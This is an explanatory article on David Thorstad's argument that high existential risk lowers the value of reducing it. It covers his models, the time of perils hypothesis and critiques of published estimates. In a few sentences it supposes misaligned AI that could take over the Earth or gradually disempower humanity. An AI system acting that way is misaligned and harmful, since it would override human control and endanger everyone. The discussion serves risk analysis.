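# David Thorstad on existential risk pessimism and the moral mathematics of existential risk

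## Why would a higher risk of extinction make preventing it worth less?

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of some other event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. Many philosophers who write about it hold that reducing this risk matters far more than work on poverty or disease. Their reasoning goes back to Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second many times worse, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Many of these philosophers also think the danger is close. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100.

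The philosopher David Thorstad argues that high estimates like these weaken the case for reducing the risk, even though people usually do more about a probable threat than an improbable one. On most of the models he examines, the higher the risk, the less it is worth to reduce it. He calls the view that existential risk this century is very high "existential risk pessimism", and sets the risk at 20% to have a number to work with. The "astronomical value thesis" is the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. Thorstad argues that pessimism threatens this thesis.

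Thorstad reaches this conclusion while granting his opponents' ethical assumptions. He lets them calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results, and count a world with more good lives as a better one. He disputes only the result of this calculation.

Thorstad worked at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, from July 2020 to August 2023, then moved to Vanderbilt University. He first made the argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), the institute's working paper 1-2022. He revised it as *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023), working paper 6-2023, which the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs* published the same year. A companion piece, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), working paper 7-2023, criticises other writers'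 calculations of the value of reducing risk. The journal *Ethics* published it in 2024, and PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists it under the shorter title *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

The argument uses an older model that Ord devised in an unpublished draft and later published in short form as an appendix to *The Precipice*. Thomas Adamczewski worked from the draft in *The expected value of the long-term future* (Adamczewski 2017). Thorstad's 2022 paper credits both men, though Adamczewski has said that the model is Ord's and that he mostly just explained it.

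### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts with what he calls the Simple Model. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of catastrophe, r, and that every catastrophe causes human extinction, after which there is no further value.

Humanity gets the value of the present century only by surviving it, which has probability 1 − r. It gets the value of the next century only by surviving both, which has probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the world is therefore

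v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

This geometric series adds up to v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the world is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one, so anyone who believes the risk is that high in every century expects a short future. At 2% the world is worth 49v, and at 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and that the action has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. Survival brings v for the present century plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, and those two together come to v/r. Multiply the extra chance of survival by what survival is worth:

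fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on r. If r is 20%, a 10% cut lowers this century's risk to 18%. That adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If r is 2%, the same proportional cut lowers the risk to 1.8%. That adds only 0.2 points, but survival is now worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. At the higher risk, the cut is ten times as likely to make the difference between survival and extinction, but the future it saves is expected to last only a tenth as long, because the same high risk returns every century.

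So on the Simple Model, pessimism doesn't affect the value of reducing risk. The model also caps that value at v, the value of one more century, even if this century's risk is eliminated entirely (f = 1). *High risk, low reward* gives the example of an action that cuts this century's risk by one trillionth. Its expected value is one trillionth of that of a century of human existence, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

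### Three ways to change the model

Thorstad considers these assumptions restrictive and looks for a version of the model in which high risk is compatible with astronomical value.

Perhaps a proportional cut is the wrong thing to measure, since getting from 20% to 10% is probably harder than getting from 2% to 1%, although both halve the risk. If f is instead an absolute cut, in percentage points, the same multiplication gives a gain of f × v/r. One point off a 20% risk is then worth 0.05v, while one point off a 2% risk is worth 0.5v. This is worse for the pessimist, because a higher risk now reduces the value of a given cut, whereas before it made no difference. The gain is still at most v, because the cut can't be larger than the risk itself.

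Whether a given effort lowers risk by a fixed proportion or by a fixed number of percentage points is an empirical question. On the Simple Model, a higher risk makes the effort more valuable only if the effort removes a larger *fraction* of a large risk than of a small one. That could happen if the risk is high because nobody has yet taken the easy precautions. Even then, the effort would be worth at most v.

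A more promising change is to let value grow. Future centuries may hold more people, living longer and better lives. Thorstad tries linear growth, where the Nth century from now is worth N times the present one, and then growth with the square and the cube of N. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes fv/r under linear growth, fv(2 − r)/r² under quadratic growth and fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ under cubic growth. For a 10% cut the figures are these, with the Simple Model's constant value in the top row:

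| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

If later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones, cutting extinction risk is worth more at any level of risk, but the gain is much larger when the risk is low. Under linear growth, the cut is worth a hundred times as much at a risk of 0.2% as at 20%. The ratio is about 11,000 under quadratic growth and more than a million under cubic growth. It rises because faster growth puts more of the future's value in later centuries, which humanity is unlikely to reach if the risk is high.

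How bad the pessimist's column looks depends on what counts as astronomical value, and Thorstad gives no threshold. Sixty centuries' worth of value is a great deal by most standards, but far less than the billions of years of flourishing that people usually cite when arguing for reducing existential risk.

The third change concerns how long the benefit lasts. Perhaps people today can found institutions that lower the risk in later centuries too. On the Simple Model, eliminating the risk for the next N centuries gains only Nv, so an institution that eliminated it for 300 years would add three centuries of value. Thorstad then grants the much stronger assumption that an action could cut the risk by a fraction f in *every* century, forever. This would be worth fv/(r(1 − f)). If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut lowers it to 18% and raises the value of the world from 4v to about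 4.56v. A permanent 90% cut lowers the risk to 2% and gains 45v.

The value given by the formula goes to infinity as f approaches 1. Thorstad replies that he knows of no proposal that could eliminate existential risk for all time. The effects of most real projects would presumably last longer than a century but not forever, and Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to let that persistence vary.

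### Which assumptions do the work

Constant risk does most of it. At 20% per century, humanity has about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and about two chances in ten billion of lasting a hundred. Almost nothing that happens after that can matter to the sum. Yet the estimates that make people pessimists are estimates for this century. Ord's one in six covers the period to 2100, and the models then apply a similar figure to every century that follows. A pessimist can accept the number for now and reject it for later. That is the time of perils hypothesis, on which the risk is high today but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the dangerous period. Thorstad considers it the best way out for his opponents, and he doubts it. (There is also the matter of how to act when unsure which model is right, which none of these formulas addresses.)

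The assumption that every catastrophe causes extinction seems to matter less. Thorstad says in a footnote that relaxing it in the natural ways would not make reducing risk more important, though he doesn't work through a model. This seems right for most cases, since a catastrophe that leaves some value behind is less bad and so less valuable to prevent. But it would be wrong about a catastrophe that left behind a world worse than no world.

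The assumption of slow growth is more fragile than the table suggests. With steady exponential growth and a 20% risk per century, the value of the world becomes infinite if each century is at least 25% better than the last, which takes growth of only about 0.2% a year. Thorstad answers that nobody should expect exponential growth to continue indefinitely. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Value also does not rise in proportion to wealth. Elon Musk is more than a million times richer than Thorstad, but Thorstad doubts that Musk is a million times better off.

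Thorstad is also wary of cubic growth. People who argue for it usually assume that settlers will leave Earth in every direction at a fixed speed, so the volume of settled space will grow with the cube of time. Thorstad points out that demographic models project a shrinking population, that few societies would keep up such single-minded expansion for many centuries, and that the expansion would have to begin soon to help much.

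But growth could be very fast without going on for ever. In an online discussion of the argument, a reader objected that a civilisation bent on using resources would expand in a short burst and then run out of room. Its value per century would climb steeply and then level off, following a logistic curve. The reader added that humanity now uses so little of the sun's energy that the plateau could easily be more than a billion times the value of the present century.

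Thorstad conceded that he had not considered logistic growth and invited the reader to work it out. He added that his conclusions seemed to hold up under quite rapid growth. At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut is worth about 1,085v if value grows with the fourth power of time and about 24,000v if it grows with the fifth. He thought it striking that so much growth was needed to match the effect of a little optimism about risk. He also argued that any amount of future value counts for little if humanity is sufficiently unlikely to reach it.

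How far that second reply holds depends on when the plateau arrives. Suppose, for simplicity, that value stays at v for a while and then jumps to a billion v per century, with the risk at 20% throughout. If the jump comes after a hundred centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 0.12v, hardly more than on the Simple Model. If it comes after ten centuries, the same cut is worth about 10.7 million v. So a constant risk of 20% rules out astronomical value only if the great improvements come slowly or late. The direction of Thorstad's result still holds, because with the jump after ten centuries and a risk of 2%, the cut would be worth about 82 million v. The pessimist still has an enormous reason to act, though a smaller one than the optimist.

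### What Thorstad concludes, and what he concedes

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a plain-language summary for an Oxford ethics blog, Thorstad observes that people who want more work on existential risk tend to argue that the danger is great, while sceptics tend to answer that it is small. If the models are roughly right, each side's argument supports the other's conclusion unless one of them adds a further claim, such as a reason to expect safety later.

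The main challenge would be to longtermism, roughly the view that the best things we can do now are best because of their effects on the far future. Longtermists often cite reducing existential risk as an example, and many of them are also pessimists. Thorstad argues that if they remain pessimists but give up the time of perils hypothesis, the value of reducing risk may be too low to support longtermism in many of the decisions people face. The same problem might affect other efforts to improve the distant future, because a high risk makes it doubtful that there will be a distant future to improve.

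The models also bear on discounting, the practice of giving future benefits less weight than present ones. Some critics of longtermism appeal to pure time preference, the idea that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later, which many philosophers find hard to defend. Thorstad suggests that pessimism could support discounting without this assumption, since a benefit that probably won't arrive is worth less in expectation. A 20% risk per century is equivalent to a discount rate of a little over 0.2% a year, whereas economists commonly use several percent. Over ten thousand years, though, even this low rate shrinks a benefit's expected value by a factor of about five billion.

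A high risk of extinction also affects the objection that consequentialism, the view that people should do whatever has the best results, is too demanding. The older form of this objection is that well-off people would have to give much of their money to the poor. Some recent writers think the demand is even greater because the future is so large. People today may have to spend much of their wealth on future generations, and neglect present poverty and injustice to do so. Thorstad thinks high risk weakens this newer demand, though it doesn't answer the older objection. If gains in the far future are unlikely to materialise, consequentialists may do better to direct resources to people who are alive now.

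Thorstad grants that his arguments do not show that reducing existential risk is a waste of money. He has some sympathy with Ord's lament that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction, and he allows that further work could be quite valuable at present levels of spending. Some projects may be so cost-effective that their benefits to people alive today justify them, and his arguments do little to challenge those.

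For projects of that kind, the ordinary intuition about large risks is correct. On the Simple Model, a 10% cut in risk is worth 0.1v in total. Of that, 0.02v falls within this century if the risk is 20%, but only 0.002v if it is 2%. Someone who counts only value within this century should therefore care ten times as much about the cut when the risk is ten times as high.

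## Will the danger soon pass?

The time of perils hypothesis takes its name from a passage the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in the 1990s. Sagan imagined that on many planets, intelligent beings discover science and gain the power to destroy themselves. Some limit their use of this power and survive what he called the "time of perils", while others perish. In Thorstad's version, the danger lasts several centuries before it falls.

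The hypothesis needs an argument because the usual reason for pessimism suggests that the danger will grow. Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented technologies of unprecedented destructive power, and future technologies will probably be even more powerful. A pessimist who expects the danger to pass has to explain how humanity will soon learn to manage these technologies.

### How short and how safe

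In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad turns the hypothesis into a model. The risk stays at r per century for N centuries and then falls to r_l for good. As in the Simple Model, every century is worth v, and an action cuts only this century's risk, by a fraction f. The cut is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ V_safe

The part before the plus sign is the value the cut adds during the dangerous period. It can't exceed fv, the value of the cut on the Simple Model. The rest is the value the cut adds afterwards. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. The probability of then surviving the other N − 1 dangerous centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹. V_safe is the value of the future if humanity survives the dangerous period, v(1 − r_l)/r_l.

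Suppose that r is 20%, f is 10% and the later risk is 0.01% per century, so that V_safe is 9,999v. If the danger lasts two centuries, the cut is worth 0.036v during the dangerous period and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999v afterwards, about 160v in all. If the danger lasts ten centuries, humanity has only a 13% chance of surviving the nine after this one, and the total drops to about 27v. If it lasts fifty centuries, the chance of surviving the remaining 49 is about two in 100,000, and the cut is worth 0.1v, the same as if the danger never ended.

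| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

(Thorstad's text attaches the figure of 160 centuries to a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16 there.)

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so that person should spend a lot on surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever happens, so that person would do better to enjoy the time left.

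If the dangerous period is short, though, pessimism no longer lowers the value of the cut. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, the cut is worth 160v if r is 20% but only about 20v if r is 2%. With fifty dangerous centuries, the same cut is worth 0.1v at 20% and about 7.5v at 2%. The value gained after the danger is greatest when r is 1/N. So a pessimist who can show that the danger will be brief can keep the ordinary intuition that bigger risks deserve more effort.

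### Growing wiser

Sagan thought that human power had outgrown human wisdom, and Ord agrees with him. If wisdom catches up, the danger should pass. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds this hope reasonable but thinks the improvement would be far too small. Getting from 20% to 0.01% means cutting the risk by a factor of 2,000, and he doubts that moderate, familiar trends in public reasoning could reduce it nearly that much.

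Ord has a more ambitious version. He treats humanity as a single agent that is still very young, and that could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if individual people stay much as they are. Thorstad tries to work out what particular virtues might achieve. Some countries, such as China and India, have at least 5% of the world's population. If one of their governments came to care about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, so unity would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to it. As for patience, some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they were.

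The twentyfold limit seems too strict, because it covers only how much more a united world would care about existential risk. Rivalry between states also causes some of the risk. Countries keep nuclear arsenals largely because they fear each other, and a united humanity would have much less reason to keep them. This does not answer Thorstad's more basic complaint that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why humanity would become so much wiser, let alone within a few centuries.

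### Buying safety

Thorstad thinks more highly of an argument from economics. Some economists believe pollution follows a "Kuznets curve", rising while a country industrialises and falling once it is rich. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on a clean environment. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, applied this idea to existential risk.

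In Aschenbrenner's model, society divides its workers between producing consumer goods and safety. Consumption raises the risk and safety lowers it. The best allocation of resources pushes the risk towards zero, fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years, if two conditions hold. The benefit of extra consumption must shrink quickly enough as people get richer, and consumption must not raise the risk much faster than safety lowers it. Aschenbrenner grants that if those conditions fail, a catastrophe may be impossible to avert.

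Thorstad's main objection is that the model treats consumption as the source of risk. Consumption drives climate change, but pessimists worry mostly about engineered pandemics and misaligned AI (AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones), and those dangers grow with technology. He doubts that the result would hold if technology replaced consumption in that role, because producing safety also requires technology, and safety technologies can themselves be dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes research into deflecting asteroids, because people could also use the technology to steer one towards Earth. Thorstad also doubts that societies will allocate their resources in the best way. Protection from extinction benefits every country, so each would rather let the others pay for it.

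The economist Philip Trammell later joined Aschenbrenner in rebuilding the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make technology the driver and say in a footnote that they believe the new version withstands Thorstad's criticism. The risk at any moment is now proportional to

Aᵅxᵝ

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of its potential consumption that society actually enjoys, having given up the rest for the sake of safety. For any fixed x, better technology means more danger. But actual consumption is A times x. If society holds its consumption steady while technology improves, x must fall, and the risk changes in proportion to Aᵅ⁻ᵝ. It goes down only if β is greater than α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that it is, since otherwise nothing could prevent a catastrophe except the collapse of consumption. They find that under the best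 policy the risk first rises and then falls. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the benefit of extra consumption declines fast enough, a condition that they think the economic evidence supports.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the risk is 0.1% a year today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines, which gives humanity a 65% chance of never destroying itself. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years would be less than one in 22,000, as the forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of their numbers to put the peak about 25 years away, so its date isn't a forecast.

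The decline in this example is slow, about 0.4% a year in the long run. At that pace the risk would take about nineteen centuries to fall from 20% per century to 0.01%. Even so, if the risk started at 20% per century and fell by 0.4% a year from now on, humanity would have about a 57% chance of never destroying itself. Thorstad's table gives a bleaker picture, with a cut worth only 3v when the danger lasts twenty centuries, because it keeps the risk at 20% until the danger ends, which is much harder to survive than a gradual decline. So a pessimist doesn't strictly need a short time of perils, as long as the risk keeps falling, even slowly, and never stops.

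The new model meets the objection about consumption. But it assumes that safety can outpace danger (β is greater than α), and Ord's worry about asteroid deflection is a reason to doubt this. The model also still requires the best policy. The planner need not care much about the distant future, which makes the requirement less demanding, but somebody must still weigh costs and benefits on behalf of everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner list this among the limits of their result and cite work arguing that present policy is far from the best.

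Halting technology wouldn't be a safe alternative. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in a December version of their paper that if any dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero, because growth brings technical solutions and the wealth to pay for safety.

### Leaving Earth

One catastrophe can kill everyone as long as everyone lives on one planet. Sagan concluded that every civilisation that survives must become spacefaring, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković has defended the idea at length. Elon Musk gives this risk as a main reason for settling Mars.

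Thorstad accepts that settlements elsewhere would protect humanity from natural disasters, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But pessimists aren't much worried about natural disasters. Ord puts the total risk over the next century at one in six, and the natural risk at only one in ten thousand. He puts the risk from climate change, which space settlement might also help with, at one in a thousand. The largest risks in Ord's estimate could reach Mars too. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a few colonists on Mars would defeat a machine able to take over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might get years of warning, but humanity is millennia away from building them. Some writers even think expansion into space would make war more likely.

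In an online discussion, a reader replied that Thorstad underrates the protection even a small colony would give. People on Mars would live behind airlocks, monitor their environment closely and hear about a plague on Earth before it reached them. The number of colonies might then double every century, and by the time there were ten, an accident or a war would rarely destroy them all.

Thorstad agreed that Covid would probably not have made it to Mars. He said pessimists have worse threats in mind, such as a virus that infects everyone alive before anyone activates it, and that whoever could do that could probably infect a few travellers too. He also thought the rate of expansion was too high, since doubling every century would give a million settled planets in twenty centuries, and the nearest star system is more than four light years away. The reader answered that colonies don't need planets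 and could be built on asteroids.

Judging by this exchange, space settlement would help a good deal with accidents and limited wars, but much less against an enemy trying to kill everyone. A pessimist who attributes most existential risk to misaligned AI can't expect settlement to reduce that risk much.

### The argument from AI

Many pessimists, however, expect AI to end the danger as well as cause it. They argue that AI systems that greatly exceed human abilities and share human goals might deal with every other threat. Thorstad mentions this argument only in a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, where he sets it aside because it raises too many conceptual and empirical questions for one paper.

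Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many longtermists write, thought Thorstad had left out the version of the hypothesis that people actually hold. He agreed that many of them rely on AI. If the other arguments fail, he said, more depends on the AI argument, and it becomes important to get it right.

In a reply quoted on the forum's topic page *Duration of the time of perils*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that if civilisation survives, the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. Shulman expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation to deal with biological threats, and aligned AI, which shares human goals, to block misaligned AI. Aligned AI could also police treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman puts the chance of reaching such a robustly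 safe state above one half.

The danger from AI may also come only once. In conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) distinguish the risk of living with a dangerous technology, which lasts as long as the technology does, from the risk of developing a new one. If superhuman AI is dangerous mainly when it is first developed, people who survive its arrival would then have a powerful AI to protect them from the next danger.

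This bears on a question that a commenter asked in the discussion of *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025). Many people who work on AI safety are very pessimistic about aligning AI. If Thorstad is right that pessimism lowers the value of their work, why don't they quit and give their money to a malaria charity? One answer is that for a danger that lasts a single century, N is 1 and a cut adds fr to the chance of reaching safety, so a larger risk makes the same proportional cut more valuable. Pessimism about alignment would be a reason to quit only if it meant that nobody could make such a cut.

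But to bring lasting safety, aligned AI would also have to remove other dangers and keep them away. Thorstad pointed out that Ord's estimate includes 8.6% for human-made dangers other than AI. If those dangers stayed as they are, a future without any AI risk would be worth fewer than eleven centuries like this one.

The most detailed account of what this would take is *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It lists 18 premises that the AI argument may need. Five concern the fall in risk: aligned AI must be able to solve the other existential risks, stop misaligned AI, stay aligned indefinitely, and never come under the control of a malicious group, and no unforeseen danger can turn up. Bernard finds all the premises uncertain and thinks it reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability. If each premise had an independent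 50% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be about four in a million.

Bernard rightly warns against taking that figure seriously. The premises are correlated, since an AI able to solve every other risk could probably also stop a misaligned rival. Some premises may not be necessary. Several others are only claims that AI is dangerous now, which a pessimist already believes, or ethical claims, and Thorstad grants his opponents' ethical assumptions. The five premises about the fall in risk would have a 3% chance of all being true if each had a 50% chance, and a 24% chance if each had a 75% chance, so the argument is far from proven but not absurd.

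Surviving the arrival of powerful AI might not end the danger from AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes existential risks that build up through incremental progress, without a single moment of takeover. It cites a similar hypothesis by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken economic and political institutions until a shock causes a collapse. On either account, there may be no clear point at which the danger has passed.

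Thorstad also raises the possibility that the risk will fall but occasionally rise again. He argues that today's dangerous technologies and reckless leaders won't be the last. Even rare relapses would greatly weaken the case. If the risk after the time of perils is normally 0.01% per century, but each century has a one in fifty chance of being as dangerous as this one, V_safe falls from 9,999v to about 243v, and the cut worth 160v in the table is worth only about 4v. An AI that kept the peace for a thousand years and then failed would not give the pessimist the lasting safety that the table's bottom row assumes.

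Thorstad's later work on AI deals mainly with the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they far surpass human intelligence. He rejects it, as the title of his interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, shows. If he is right, this removes one fast route to lasting safety and one of the main reasons for fearing AI. Even if he is wrong, the pessimist still has to show that such powerful systems would keep humanity safe for a very long time.

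### Is a rise and a fall more surprising than a rise?

Thorstad demands such strong arguments for the hypothesis because he thinks it is very unlikely without them. The hypothesis is that existential risk has recently risen, will soon fall almost to nothing and will then stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like that. In the online discussion, he suggested that people without a specific reason to expect the fall might give the hypothesis a probability below one in a million, or even one in a billion.

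A reader replied that Thorstad was comparing the idea that the danger will soon pass with the wrong alternatives. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years, so the risk must have been low for most of that time, and pessimists believe that it is high now. Anyone who accepts both claims has already accepted the most surprising part of the story, that the risk rose, and must now decide whether it will stay high or fall again. The reader thought that dangers to individual people usually subside. Someone who falls seriously ill or is shot at tends either to die or to get back to something near normal, and hardly anyone faces a one in four chance of death again and again for a long time.

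Another reader objected that the risk could follow many other paths. It could keep climbing, wander at random, swing up and down over long periods, or jump rarely and stay at the new level. Most of these paths favour continued danger. The first reader admitted overlooking the swings and conceded that such considerations might lower the chance of a lasting fall to between one in ten and one in a thousand, but still thought one in a million was far too low.

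The first reader also suggested that a person who slept until the 41st century would expect to wake in a world less dangerous than ours. But the sleeper would know that humanity had survived until then, and we don't know that it will. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that the risk is 20% in every century and a 1% chance that it is 0.1%. If they woke after twenty centuries and found people still alive, they should think the two about equally likely. That discovery would be good news, but it doesn't give people today a better chance of surviving.

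The pessimist needs the total risk to fall only to about where it was before modern technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the fossil record and the history of natural disasters, that natural causes threaten humanity with extinction at a rate below one in 870,000 a year. That is roughly 0.01% per century, the later risk in the bottom row of Thorstad's table. Odds of a million to one against such a fall therefore look excessive. In the past, though, the risk was that low because nobody knew how to destroy humanity. People now have that knowledge and will presumably keep it, so some institution or machine would have to stop them from using it for as long as humanity lasts, which at 0.01% per century is about a million years on average.

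## What mistakes does Thorstad find in estimates of the value of reducing risk?

In the companion paper on moral mathematics, Thorstad examines other people's published estimates. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of fourteen cents each. The charity evaluator GiveWell puts the cost of saving a life from malaria with bed nets at about $5,000. Many ethical objections to longtermism could hardly close a gap that wide, so Thorstad checks the calculations. He argues that they count risk over the whole future when they should count it century by century, ignore the risks a project doesn't reduce, and assume that the population will be about as large as its surroundings can support.

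### Cumulative risk

In a 2013 article, Bostrom imagines that one billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. If each lives for a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 100 million lives in expectation (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶). Bostrom calls the scenario conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

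Thorstad points out that this multiplication credits the action with all ten million centuries. It works only if the 10⁻⁸ is a cut in cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole billion years. People today mostly affect period risk, the chance of a catastrophe in their own century or one soon after, and the two can be very far apart. If the risk per century is a constant r, humanity lasts the billion years with probability

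(1 − r)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

For this to reach even 10⁻⁸, r must be at most about 1.8 in a million. (The natural logarithm of 10⁻⁸ is −18.4, and dividing by ten million centuries gives the rate. Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, a slip that doesn't affect his argument.) A pessimist's 20% is more than 100,000 times higher. Thorstad calls Bostrom's claim "badly misleading", though not strictly false, because it makes an enormous change sound tiny. He says this in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the blog version that Eevee and Thorstad (2023) posted to the Effective Altruism Forum.

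In the Simple Model, the risk is the same in every century. If that risk is 20% and someone lowers this century's risk by 10⁻⁸, the gain is 10⁻⁸ × 1 billion ÷ 0.2, or 50 lives.

But the action Bostrom describes doesn't have to make the later centuries safe. In the forum discussion of Thorstad's paper, Ord replied that Bostrom needs only some chance that the risk will fall very low for other reasons. Ord thinks a chance of one in a million would do, and considers the true chance much higher. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so very low rates of extinction do occur. (It is one survivor among a great many lineages, though, so it is better evidence that such survival is possible than that it is likely.)

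Ord is right about what the action has to achieve, but a one-in-a-million chance of lasting the full billion years isn't enough for Bostrom's own scenario. If that is humanity's chance after surviving this century, the same 10⁻⁸ cut in risk gains 100 lives from those long futures. For the cut to gain 100 million, the safe future would have to contain 10²² lives, which would require leaving Earth or creating digital minds. The earthbound figure holds unchanged only if surviving this century makes the full billion years nearly certain. If the chance is 10%, the cut is worth about ten million lives, which is still a lot.

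Dan Keys, commenting on Eevee and Thorstad's post, gave a more pessimistic example. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion years after that. To add 10⁻⁸ to the chance of lasting a billion years, people would have to raise the 1% to 1.01%. That increase is ten thousand times the change Bostrom mentions, but far smaller than a 100,000-fold drop in risk. Thorstad answered that even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting so long is a fairly strong claim about the risk per century, and that a model still needs an argument even if it is assigned a probability.

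The disagreement is again about whether the danger will pass. Thorstad adds that Bostrom's figure depends on what people do over millions of later centuries, which he calls an intergenerational coordination problem. Each generation bears only a tiny part of the harm of extinction, and no generation can punish a later one for being careless. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, then 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

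That last comparison overstates the damage from a single lapse. One century at 10% risk lowers the chance of lasting a billion years by only a tenth. But if one century in every thousand were that risky, there would be ten thousand of them, and the chance of surviving them all would be practically zero. Ord praised this part of the paper. He has proposed a constitution for humanity that would commit every generation to stay within its share of a finite budget of existential risk.

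### Background risk

The second charge concerns a calculation for a particular programme. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, consider spending $250 billion to bring human and animal health systems in every country up to minimum international standards. They assume this would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20%, but the risk of extinction by only 1%, since anyone building a weapon that could kill everybody would probably design it to defeat medical defences. The cost of saving a year of life is

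C/(N × L × R)

where C is the $250 billion, N is the number of extinction-level biological catastrophes expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in one, and R is the 1% reduction. For L they use 10¹⁶ life-years, which is ten billion people for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species.

N is very uncertain, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate it in three ways. Model 1 uses the 2008 Oxford conference survey, where the median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 were 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. Model 2 starts from the chance that research on dangerous viruses causes a pandemic, and assumes that one such pandemic in ten thousand would be an existential catastrophe. Model 3 extrapolates from the death tolls of past terrorism and wars, which follow a power law, meaning that the number of events falls by a constant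 factor for each tenfold rise in deaths. Model 3 gives an extinction risk of 0.005% to 0.014% per century, and a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year.

Thorstad objects that someone saved from a biological catastrophe can still die in another kind. He splits the total risk r into a biological part b and everything else, the background risk, and assumes that r is the same in every century. At ten billion people, a century contains 10¹² life-years. If the programme cuts b by 1% in every century, it adds

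10¹² × 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b))

life-years in expectation. If it cuts b by 1% in this century only, it adds 10¹² × 0.01b/r. The table gives the resulting cost per life-year.

| Estimate of N | Original | r = 1%, cut in every century | r = 1%, cut in this century | r = 20%, cut in every century | r = 20%, cut in this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $0.125–5 | $0.25–5 | $25–500 | $50–2,000 | $250–10,000 |
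| Model 2 | $31–1,600 | $30–1,500 | $3,000–150,000 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
| Model 3 | $18–50 | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

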